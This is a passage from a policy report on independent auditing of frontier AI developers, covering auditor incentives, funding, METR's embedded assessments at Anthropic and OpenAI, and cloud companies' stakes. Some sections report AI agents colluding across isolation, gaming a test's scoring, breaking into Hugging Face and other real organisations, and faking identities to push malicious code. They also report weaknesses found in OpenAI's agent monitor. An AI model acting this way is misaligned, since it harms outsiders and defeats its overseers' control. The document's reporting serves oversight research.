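Evaluators have also tried to set their own terms. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organizations, has a standard, AEF-1, that sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in outside evaluations. In September, more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter that asks developers to use evaluators who keep full editorial control and disclose their conflicts of interest. The signatories also want developers to give several groups the same access as their own safety staff. A developer would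 then find it harder to punish one group for a critical report, because the others could confirm its findings. But developers can ignore both the standard and the letter.

### Would these auditors have reason to be honest?

The honesty condition compares an auditor's gain from a false pass with its expected loss from exposure. The table applies this condition to each regime, again assuming the client is worth $20 million to the auditor.

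| | Gain from a false pass | Chance of exposure | Loss on exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Keeps the client, $20 million | Low without a leak or a lawsuit | Reputation and damages, but no AI audit licence |
| California, current law | Keeps the client, $20 million | Somewhat higher, through complaints and stored records | Registration or IVO status as well |
| FRONTIER Act | Keeps the client, $20 million | Depends on whether CAISI tests the IVO's findings | Federal licence and the clients that need it |
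| California, if the state assigned auditors | Little beyond goodwill and possible future jobs | Depends on whether the state repeats the tests | State licence |

California's ban on fees that depend on the result doesn't change the first column. Of these measures, only assignment would greatly reduce what an auditor gains from a false pass.

The threat of losing a licence also deters an IVO less when it has few clients. If about five companies needed an IVO under the federal bill and three IVOs shared them, the threat would deter an IVO with two clients only if the chance of exposure were at least 50 per cent, leaving aside damages and other lost business. An IVO that also audited many smaller developers would have more to lose.

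Sending reports to a regulator makes a false one only somewhat more likely to be exposed, because a report that leaves out a bad result looks much like one from an auditor that found none. To tell them apart, the regulator would have to repeat some of the tests or look at the raw records. The FRONTIER Act would have the Government Accountability Office review the assessors' market every year for capacity, barriers to entry and independence. The office might notice that developers keep moving to the same lenient firm, but the review is not designed to find a particular false report.

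### Paying auditors from a common fund

Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, wants companies and governments to pool money to pay evaluators, so that developers no longer pay them directly. She compares the current arrangement to the market for bond ratings before 2008. Anthropic has also endorsed pooled funding, according to Jefferson Public Radio.

Paying auditors from a common fund would achieve little if developers still chose their own auditors, because an auditor that lost a client would lose the same $20 million whether the developer or the fund paid. Gujarat's trial tested a common fund only together with other changes. Even with a fund, a developer could give the evaluator poor access or answer its questions slowly.

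The fund's managers would become powerful too. If contributions were voluntary, developers could threaten to stop paying when the findings embarrassed them. A compulsory levy would prevent that. A levy of 0.1 per cent on combined revenue of $50 billion would raise $50 million, enough for five audits a year at $10 million each. But the government would then influence who got the money, and it might prefer evaluators who share its views on AI. A compulsory fee also does not protect a body from politicians, who nearly abolished the fee-funded American accounting inspectorate in 2025.

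Low prices are another danger. A fund that always chose the cheapest bid could end up with audits as underpriced as those in Gujarat before the reform. Even a fund that paid a generous flat fee would have to check the work.

California's experts recommend a surcharge on what developers pay their auditors, which would help fund CalCompute, a planned public cloud service. A percentage surcharge would add most to the most expensive audits, so a developer that could choose its audit would have another reason to buy a cheap one. The state could use the surcharge to pay a second team to repeat some of the tests.

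Insurers offer another way to separate the auditor's pay from the developer. Brundage expects some of them to demand an independent evaluation before they insure an AI company or a business that relies on AI. An insurer that has to pay for accidents wants to know about weak safeguards, and it could pick the auditor itself. But it would have no financial reason to care about damage beyond the policy's limit, and a company insured for $1 billion could cause far more damage than that.

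### Too few qualified auditors

The Malackowskis write that Illinois requires audits from a profession that does not yet exist. Large accounting firms know how to check an organization against a written standard but would need to add expertise in frontier models. Specialist evaluators have that expertise but mostly test models and do not certify that companies comply with rules. In their guidelines, Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology and his colleagues call for experts in fields from cybersecurity to mental health and say auditors should also examine the incentives inside AI companies.

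Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors form consortia or hire subcontractors. An accounting firm might sign the report while specialists did the testing. The signing partner would still need to understand the specialists' work. FTX's auditors, for example, reportedly failed to understand their client's technology.

Amuse on X warns that a small developer could run out of money while waiting for one of a handful of licensed assessors. It suggests publishing waiting times and letting developers take valid evidence from one assessor to another. It argues that a developer's freedom to leave "keeps an assessor honest". Vehicle-test statistics suggest the opposite, at least when the client wants a pass. Letting a second assessor reuse the evidence could still be sensible if that assessor also had to see everything the first one had found and explain any disagreement.

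A shortage of auditors has the advantage of making a false pass less profitable. If an auditor with a waiting list could replace a lost client within a year, it would gain about $2 million from a false pass instead of $20 million. With a 5 per cent chance of exposure, a potential loss of $40 million would then be enough to deter it, instead of $400 million. But few companies are large enough to replace a frontier developer as a client.

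Governments could also assess models themselves. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that, because there are roughly five frontier developers, government-run assessments could be faster and more independent than those of a private profession built from scratch. Representative Josh Gottheimer also wants compulsory government review of the most advanced models and has said that private audits alone are not enough. The Washington Examiner commentary argues instead for licensing private verifiers because the necessary tests do not exist yet. Government testers may also be short-staffed. Under the framework that the Institute for Security and Technology analyses, CAISI would have to evaluate a model before its release, but the developer could proceed if CAISI missed its deadline.

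The EU code's exception for developers that cannot find an evaluator creates a similar problem. A developer has little reason to help train more evaluators if a shortage excuses it from a test. EU regulators could reduce the problem by keeping a list of qualified evaluators and checking whether they were really unavailable.

### Doing only what the law requires

Bauer-Kahan worries that companies may test their models mainly to reassure the public, and thinks strong legal requirements can prevent this. O'Shaughnessy points out organizations tend to do the minimum when they undergo an assessment only because the law demands it. He told Jefferson Public Radio that this can make it harder for assessors to win support inside a company for deeper changes.

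Both may be right, because they are about different companies. Assessors may get more help from a developer that invites them than any law could compel. They may get only the legal minimum from one that would never have invited them, but without the law they would get nothing. The risk is that the first developer also cuts back to that minimum once competitors can comply more cheaply.

To avoid duplicate work, California's SB 813 requires the agency to let developers reuse earlier audits and reports, as far as practicable, if they meet the new requirements. The agency's criteria will determine how much earlier work counts. A law-firm note on Mondaq mentions general certificates for AI management and information security as candidates, but says someone would have to check what they leave out. Such certificates can show that a company has written procedures, but may reveal little about whether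 its newest model is dangerous.

Siegel-Singh proposes that evaluators share their results so that other evaluators can judge the quality of the work. This would make it harder for a developer to pass off a superficial audit as a thorough one. Under AB 1405, however, the report goes to the developer, which has little reason to share a superficial one with people who could criticize it.

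## Reports from assessors working inside AI companies

No American law yet requires an AI developer to let outside assessors work inside the company, but Anthropic and OpenAI both allowed this in 2026. The few resulting reports are the most direct evidence so far of what assessors can learn there and how much of it they can make public. The nonprofit METR worked on most of them.

### METR's money and its access

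METR is funded by donations, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports. It accepts no compensation for assessing risks, according to METR's *Featured Research*, but companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and free tokens, the units of text by which developers bill for model use. METR gets some benefit from this help beyond the assessments, because it also uses it for its research and engineering.

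The same page lists 22 assessments from March 2023 to September 2026, and METR marks 19 of them as partnerships with a company. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, which anyone can download. METR would therefore lose no fee by publishing a harsh report, but it could lose the access that most of its work depends on.

METR has acknowledged that some of its staff also have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. The laboratory studies of auditor bias suggest that these ties can sway someone who is trying to be fair. They don't show that METR's conclusions are wrong, and METR has published several that were unfavourable to the companies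 that hosted its assessors.

### Anthropic's terms

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept to its safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the same pledge for his company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a team from METR had started work.

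The team's six members have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, which carries a Reuters report. Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture remain off limits. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks. The company worries that architectural details could leak because evaluators may also work for its competitors, but it says it will generally try to share them when a question really requires it.

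The six also work apart from the rest of METR. Even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the six's work. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but it also prevents colleagues who might spot a mistake from looking at the underlying evidence.

Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions only within narrow categories fixed beforehand, and METR can publicly object to a redaction as long as it does not reveal the redacted contents. These terms took some negotiation. Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what outside reviewers published, because they feared exposing trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had since become more open.

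Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators. METR is in the third, and evaluators in the first two get less access. Those in the first tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. One of them is SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the second tier will receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. Readers of an outside review therefore need to know the evaluator's tier, because Anthropic could have approved a favourable first-tier report and blocked others.

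Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners regulators station inside large banks, though it concedes the parallel is imperfect. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that the comparison works against Anthropic, because large banks get whole teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. In his view, six people who must both read a frontier developer's internal documents and design their own tests will leave something unreviewed, and he would treat their findings as those of a pilot. John Strand, who owns another security firm, welcomes the arrangement as exactly the oversight people have been asking for.

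Krell objects that there are too few assessors, which Anthropic could address by inviting more. Gyges raises the more basic objection that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes, whereas a bank cannot remove its examiners.

### How fast Anthropic is improving its models

METR's first big report from inside Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), came out on 5 November. It came from an earlier project with different terms, not from the six embedded staff. The report examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's development of further AI. If each model helps to build the next one faster, dangerous abilities could appear before anyone has prepared for them.

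METR's assessment of Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). That is about 28 weeks of one person's time. METR held some fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. It took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse the data. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR did not try out the unreleased models itself or ask to.

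The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how quickly the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. It could include models the company had never released by dating them from the day most employees could use them. Three such models had finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

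Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks are, most of which fit the data about equally well, give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

The result also depends on how fast Anthropic was improving before. For example, if scores used to rise by 10 points a year and now rise by 19 (both numbers are invented), the ratio is 1.9. If the earlier rate was really 14 points, the ratio is only about 1.4. METR also gets 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. It suggests that the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

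METR's overall judgement also draws on the interviews and internal records. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on clearly specified tasks. A figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. On the simplest reading, if the rate has doubled from 1 to 2, AI added 0.8 and everything else added 0.2. METR calls the 80 per cent figure substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff disagreed on the share, including one employee who thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal emoji polls on the company's Slack, employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them roughly twelve times faster. METR treats the polls as very loose evidence. A researcher who sets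 up an experiment in an hour may still wait days for it to run.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic's cloud providers could check part of the argument against their billing records, but the rest relies on records that only Anthropic has.

### What Anthropic withheld

For this project, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR sent it a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. The published version therefore has a table of what METR saw but could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of forecasts and of possible bottlenecks.

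METR found no convincing sign that Anthropic would run short of data, computing power or new ideas within the next twelve months. This finding is a large part of its case that progress could speed up further. METR's view of these potential bottlenecks changed during the assessment, and it warns that it may have missed some. An outside specialist might know of one but cannot tell whether METR considered it.

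Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, defended the redactions but accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. He wrote that an account of exactly what is driving the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would add to the risk METR is worried about.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) made the opposing case before the report came out. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but was writing in her own name. She argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies do not make standardized claims that an auditor could simply confirm. Under those conditions, researchers can't develop safety standards from an evaluator's verdict alone and need to see and debate the evidence.

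McCandlish is worried about competitors, however, and a second group of qualified outsiders could read the full report in confidence without revealing anything to them. That would not satisfy Cotra, who wants a public argument, but it would be a real check on METR. A government testing body would be an obvious choice for this second group.

The 15 October terms are stricter on Anthropic because they limit redactions to categories set in advance. They may not have changed the outcome much, since the announcement lists compute and training information as commercially sensitive, and much of the November evidence was of that kind.

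Anthropic also withdrew one of the questions partway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR had planned to check how the company divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. A cloud company's bill would not show this split, since it does not record the purpose of the work.

One of METR's assessors had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without this conflict of interest review the assessor's work. California's new rules for registered auditors would have prohibited the job talks if they overlapped with the assessment.

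### Two versions of a risk report

Inside access gave METR information that was missing from Anthropic's public documents. In a public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. It gave METR a private version with a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

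Anthropic's public statement that the figure was less than two was accurate by the company's own estimate of 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative, and concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that the models it had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Cotra goes further: based on her reading of the November report and Anthropic's scaling policy, she thinks the company has already crossed the threshold it calls "dramatic acceleration".

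These disagreements are better evidence of METR's candour than the headline about doubling. Anthropic was preparing to go public that month, and some investors may have been pleased to hear that its models were improving twice as fast, even if it was awkward for a chief executive who had just called for a slower pace. A company is less likely to welcome being told in public that its risk report had understated the problem.

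### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of the agents' hacking abilities. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself. Two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated the break-in. Mother Jones reports that they initially had two days on site and that two further invitations brought the total to six.

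METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. These agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. Reading everything themselves in six eight-hour days would have given the three researchers about seven seconds per item. They handed much of the reading to AI agents, which they acknowledged have significantly worse judgement than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that these agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

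An inquiry of this size can establish that agents communicated when they were not supposed to, because a few clear messages are enough to show it. It provides much weaker evidence that nothing else went wrong, since an AI reader may have skipped a message that revealed another problem.

METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, also spent three weeks testing the system that monitors the agents OpenAI uses internally. They found weaknesses in the system as it existed until 21 July. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected its production systems, but METR has not verified this.

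### OpenAI's four assessors

Under OpenAI's agreements of 16 November, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire each have a different subject and terms. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes much of the detail from OpenAI and the assessors.

| Assessor | What it examines | What and whom it can see | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice | Selected models, some unreleased; training data and records; monitoring systems; staff whom OpenAI has approved | Two reports, with methods, conclusions and limitations |
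| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a further test of its monitoring, agreed in outline | Versions of the model from that run, its training records and its monitoring records | Findings, after redaction of confidential information |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own tests of alignment after training | Models, safety documents and researchers whom OpenAI has approved | Findings, after redaction of confidential information |
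| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | "Deep access" to models and systems, not defined further | Lessons and findings; OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

Apollo has six people working inside OpenAI for four months and has published the clearest terms for this kind of arrangement. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not request a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them.

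A separate rule covers information from conversations with staff. If an employee tells Apollo that a team ignored a warning from the monitoring system, Apollo cannot publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule keeps rumours from being reported as fact, but it also lets OpenAI keep a true statement out of the report if Apollo cannot establish it another way.

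METR can set its own priorities within the one training run, which gives it more freedom than a fixed list of tests would. But OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the assessment would be less expansive than the one METR proposed in October. METR wrote at the time that independent researchers should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

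Goodfire is a company, and its agreement is the least like an audit. Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. He also relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He reasonably takes the refusal as a sign of good motives. But a possible buyer can offer an assessor's owners far more than any audit fee, and a company that has refused once can still sell later.

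### Measured against the pledge

In September, Altman pledged to match Anthropic's pledge, so Amodei's wording is a fair standard for judging the November agreements. Amodei described evaluators with continuous access like an employee's, who check whether the company keeps its safety commitments and report incidents. The November agreements give four groups access to particular material for particular questions. None has a general task of reporting incidents.

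Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seem really able to talk to OpenAI employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. She thinks interviews matter because employees tell assessors what they have overlooked. If an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance. Mother Jones, whose parent organization is suing OpenAI over copyright, objects that in many cases OpenAI also approves the members of the assessors' teams.

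OpenAI points to the lack of standards for embedded work and answers that it is giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the safety claims at issue. It also has a process for assessors to get official statements about things they have learned informally. OpenAI calls these agreements a first phase.

Both sides have a point, but about different promises. OpenAI presents the agreements as support for its commitments under the White House Accord, and Mowshowitz finds it plausible that they satisfy those commitments. However, the agreements do not give anyone employee-like access. The lack of standards does not really explain this, because Anthropic also lacked standards a month earlier and still let six METR staff work much as its own risk assessors do.

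OpenAI also has a legal reason to be careful about what assessors write. California sued it the week of the announcement, and the state's attorney general cited 80 incidents that he said showed a loss of control. A damaging passage in an assessor's report could become evidence in such a case.

### Three dismissals

OpenAI also dismissed three employees who worked on safety, who said afterwards that they feared the company was retreating from its promise of embedded evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. After the November announcement, he wrote that Altman's tweet about employee-like access had been "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

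Boise State Public Radio's account does not include OpenAI's reasons for the dismissals, so readers cannot tell from it whether Korbak's work with the evaluators had anything to do with his. His criticism of the agreements is based on their terms, which anyone can compare with the pledge, so it does not depend on why he was dismissed.

The dismissals could still affect the assessments. An employee deciding whether to tell Apollo about a problem will not know the full story either, and may keep quiet to be safe. Readers of the published report would not be able to tell that the conversation never happened. California protects an audit firm's own staff. The people an assessor interviews also need protection, and the assessor needs a chance to speak to them without the developer present. METR proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff.

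### Tests that reached real targets

An outside tester can also do damage. ITPro identified the AI testing firm Irregular in a headline as the source of "misconfigurations" that led to incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic had disclosed in July that three of its models broke into three real organizations during misconfigured tests, the Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The organizations had not agreed to take part in the tests.

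Government testers have had a similar problem. Anthropic reports that during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a Claude model invented false identities and used them to press a real volunteer programmer to accept malicious code. The institute says its investigations have found no evidence of real-world harm.

Responsibility in such cases is hard to divide, because the tester sets up the environment but the developer supplies the model and may have agreed to the set-up. The bargaining and collusion models discussed earlier omit this kind of harm because the inspectors in them only observe. Testing an AI model's ability to attack computers requires giving it something to attack, and a mistake in the set-up can lead it to attack a real system instead of a simulated one.

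The tester then has a stake in what any later inquiry finds, since a report that blames the model's unexpected behaviour is better for the tester's business than one that blames the tester's configuration. Someone other than the tester and the developer should therefore investigate. It would also make sense for a law that licenses AI auditors to require insurance against damage to outsiders, because a third organization whose systems are broken into during a test has no contract with either company.

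### What a few invited assessors can tell us

| Case | Access | Payment | Control of publication | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR on Anthropic's pace, August to October | Internal data and about 15 interviews; Anthropic could decline requests | None; free tokens | METR drew the conclusions; Anthropic could redact anything non-public | Models probably improving about twice as fast; most of the key evidence withheld |
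| METR's embedded team at Anthropic, from October | Much like internal risk assessors | None, under METR's policy | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can dispute | Report to come |
| Hugging Face inquiry, OpenAI | Six days on site | None to METR | METR published its own report | About 700 agents joined the attack |
| Test of OpenAI's monitoring | Three weeks inside | None to METR | METR and Redwood reported their findings | Weaknesses found; patches not verified by METR |
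| OpenAI's four agreements, from November | Different for each assessor | None to METR; ITPro and Mother Jones give no terms for the others | OpenAI can redact confidential information | Reports to come |

METR notes that it could lose access in future because of its complaints about redactions, though this has not happened so far. METR helped expose weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring, and OpenAI then agreed in outline to another test of the same kind. METR had also reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports before Anthropic gave it desk space. METR (2026) published the original and updated texts of its review of the February report, with an account of the differences, and said it expected Anthropic to change the public version of the report.

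That is encouraging, but both companies had just disclosed that their models had attacked real organizations, and dropping a well-known critic then would have looked terrible. A developer under less scrutiny might have been less patient, and an evaluator that had lost its access early would not appear in a table like this one.

Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration at Anthropic, so the team seems to have changed its mind. This counts against the suspicion that the assessors went in to confirm what they already believed, though it does not prove that their new view is right.

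Assessors can make criticism safer by publishing it about several companies at once. For its first Frontier Risk Report in May, METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarizes the conclusion that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", running without people's knowledge. Because the assessment covered four companies, any one that objected would have had to explain why the other three did not.

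Nobody has repeated any of these assessments the way engineering colleges repeated Gujarat's pollution readings. No second team has gone through Anthropic's training records or the messages that OpenAI's agents sent, so we cannot tell from METR's reports how often an embedded assessor misses a problem or plays it down. McCandlish has promised Anthropic's own analysis of how fast it is moving, which will be useful to compare with METR's but comes from the company being assessed.

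The cases also come from companies that chose to take part. A developer with something serious to hide could decline to invite assessors. It could also withdraw a single question halfway through, as Anthropic did with the check on computing power, whatever its reasons were.

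## Who owns, funds and lobbies: the intermediaries' interests in the rules

AI developers decide whether to give assessors access, and they also lobby over laws that may require them to do so. The firms that sell them computing power and the people who hope to audit them lobby over these laws too. Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 made some of these interests unusually easy to see, because a company that sells shares to the American public must disclose its largest shareholders, main contracts and known conflicts of interest.

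### What the cloud companies own and sell

In its prospectus, Anthropic calls the cloud providers "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs*. Amazon and Google own shares in Anthropic, rent it chips, sell its Claude models to their own cloud customers and make rival models. Sales through cloud marketplaces, including Microsoft's, made up 48 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. The cloud providers kept about 16 cents of every dollar of such sales in 2025, according to a calculation in Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026).

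Microsoft's main tie is to OpenAI, which brought it $10 billion between July and September 2026. That was almost 11 per cent of Microsoft's revenue, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026). Microsoft also agreed in November 2025 to invest in Anthropic, which committed to buying $30 billion of computing power from Microsoft's Azure cloud, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025).

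Amazon has invested in both developers. By the end of July 2026 it had paid its full $50 billion investment in OpenAI, in a deal that also expanded OpenAI's contracts with Amazon's cloud, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2026). LiFO's *Amazon* reports that Amazon paid the last $35 billion although OpenAI had met neither condition for it.

Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* gives the shareholdings in Anthropic after its listing, and CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* gives the dates of its supply contracts.

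| | Stake in OpenAI | Stake in Anthropic | Computing power the developers have agreed to buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 24% in September 2026, down from about 27% in October 2025 | Up to $5 billion, agreed in November 2025 | OpenAI: a further $250 billion, agreed in October 2025. Anthropic: at least $44.9 billion by May 2033 |
| Amazon | About 5% | 14.7% | OpenAI: contracts that could total $100 billion over eight years. Anthropic: at least $110 billion by April 2036 |
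| Google | None reported | 13.7% | Anthropic: at least $114.5 billion by July 2033 |

Anthropic must pay these minimum amounts whether or not it uses the capacity. It writes in its prospectus, "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference." Similar terms apply to Amazon.

This changes a provider's incentive to report a customer. In the earlier illustration, the developer could punish its provider by taking its business elsewhere. Anthropic cannot easily do that to Google before 2033, so Google has some of the security of an auditor whose client can't drop it. Elon Musk's xAI, which also rents computing power to Anthropic, has much less security because Anthropic can cancel most of that arrangement, worth up to $84.5 billion, with 90 days' notice.

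The security is limited, because a provider still loses if the developer runs out of money and may lose if it stops the service itself. Anthropic can end its contract with Microsoft if Microsoft commits a material breach and doesn't fix it. A cloud company that halted a training run because it suspected a violation might be committing such a breach. A law that requires providers to cut off customers would therefore need to protect the providers from lawsuits for obeying it.

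No contract protects a compute provider from a fall in the value of its shares in an AI developer. Anthropic's shares rose by over 30 per cent on their first day, 19 November, valuing the company at about $2 trillion, according to Anews' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026). Each $1 change in the share price changes the value of Amazon's stake by about $1.9 billion and Google's by about $1.8 billion. At roughly $110 a share, a 10 per cent fall would cost Amazon about $21 billion on paper and Google about $20 billion. News that Anthropic had concealed a training run could easily cause a fall of that size. Amazon could not sell quickly, because it must hold its shares for six months to a year after the listing, as Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* reports. Amazon's and Google's shares carry no votes, so both companies would bear these losses with limited control over Anthropic.

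A provider can also gain from a finding against a developer. Google bears 13.7 per cent of any loss in Anthropic's value but keeps everything its own models earn from customers who leave Claude. Amazon's interest depends on which developer is in trouble. If a damaging report moved $100 billion of market value from OpenAI to Anthropic, Amazon would lose about $5 billion on its OpenAI stake and gain $14.7 billion on its Anthropic stake. If the value moved the other way, Amazon would be nearly $10 billion worse off. Microsoft, with 24 per cent of OpenAI, would have the opposite preference. A regulator therefore can't assume that cloud companies will always err towards leniency in their reports.

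Nvidia, which makes most of the chips these companies compete for, also has ties to both developers. It invested $30 billion in OpenAI in 2026, according to finanzen.at's *Sam Altman's OpenAI Took a $30 Billion Investment From Nvidia* (2026), and planned to invest $10 billion in Anthropic alongside its listing, according to the New York Times' *Anthropic’s Giant IPO Will Tie It Closer to Nvidia* (2026). Infobae's *Nvidia casi triplicó desde enero el valor de sus inversiones* (2026) reports that Nvidia has also guaranteed $105 billion for an OpenAI data centre in Ohio, so it would have to pay if OpenAI could not.

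Nvidia would become an intermediary if governments set up a chip registry, which would rely on its sales records, or required chips that measure their own use. An order that kept OpenAI's best model offline for a year could raise the chance that Nvidia has to pay on its guarantee. Nvidia is also buying Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents broke into in July, for about $13 billion. Because Nvidia owns shares in OpenAI, it may be less eager than an outsider to publicize another attack once the sale is complete, probably in 2027.

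Cloud companies' records may also cover less of the industry in future. Anthropic has told investors that it is moving from relying only on clouds towards dedicated data centres and chips it leases directly. It has about $161 billion of lease obligations for equipment connected with the chipmaker Broadcom. A cloud company measures how customers use its chips so that it can bill them, but a lessor that simply collects rent does not need to. If Anthropic ran the leased chips itself, it might be the only party with detailed records of how they were used.

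### Customer checks and chip exports

Cloud companies can support know-your-customer rules in principle but dislike the Commerce Department's draft. In 2023, before the department published it, Microsoft proposed that providers of powerful AI computing should know their customers. But most of the paperwork under the draft would have concerned small foreign accounts, and the government would have learned nothing from it about OpenAI's or Anthropic's own training runs, because both companies are American.

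A large provider can spread the cost of identity checks over many more customers than a small one. Microsoft's support for the principle is therefore consistent with both a real concern about misuse and a wish for rules that its smaller competitors would find harder to afford. Heim and colleagues recommend limiting the rule to customers who rent enough chips for frontier training. This would cost both large and small providers less, but it would also focus attention on their most valuable customers.

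Microsoft and Nvidia disagreed openly about chip exports, and each took the side that suited its business. In 2025 Microsoft supported the GAIN AI Act, a bill that would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China. Nvidia opposed it, and Congress left the bill out of that year's defence act. Microsoft buys such chips and would have gained priority over Chinese buyers, while Nvidia would have lost some of its freedom to choose its customers. Either company may still have been right about national security.

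The Remote Access Security Act could divide cloud companies and chipmakers. If the government restricted renting chips, cloud companies would lose customers directly. Nvidia would be affected indirectly, when data centres abroad ordered fewer chips because they could no longer rent them to Chinese firms. So a cloud company might favour limits on selling chips but oppose limits on renting them, and a chipmaker might prefer the reverse. Amazon has another interest, because it makes chips that compete with Nvidia's and wants OpenAI and Anthropic to use them. These are inferences from what the companies sell, and their actual positions could differ.

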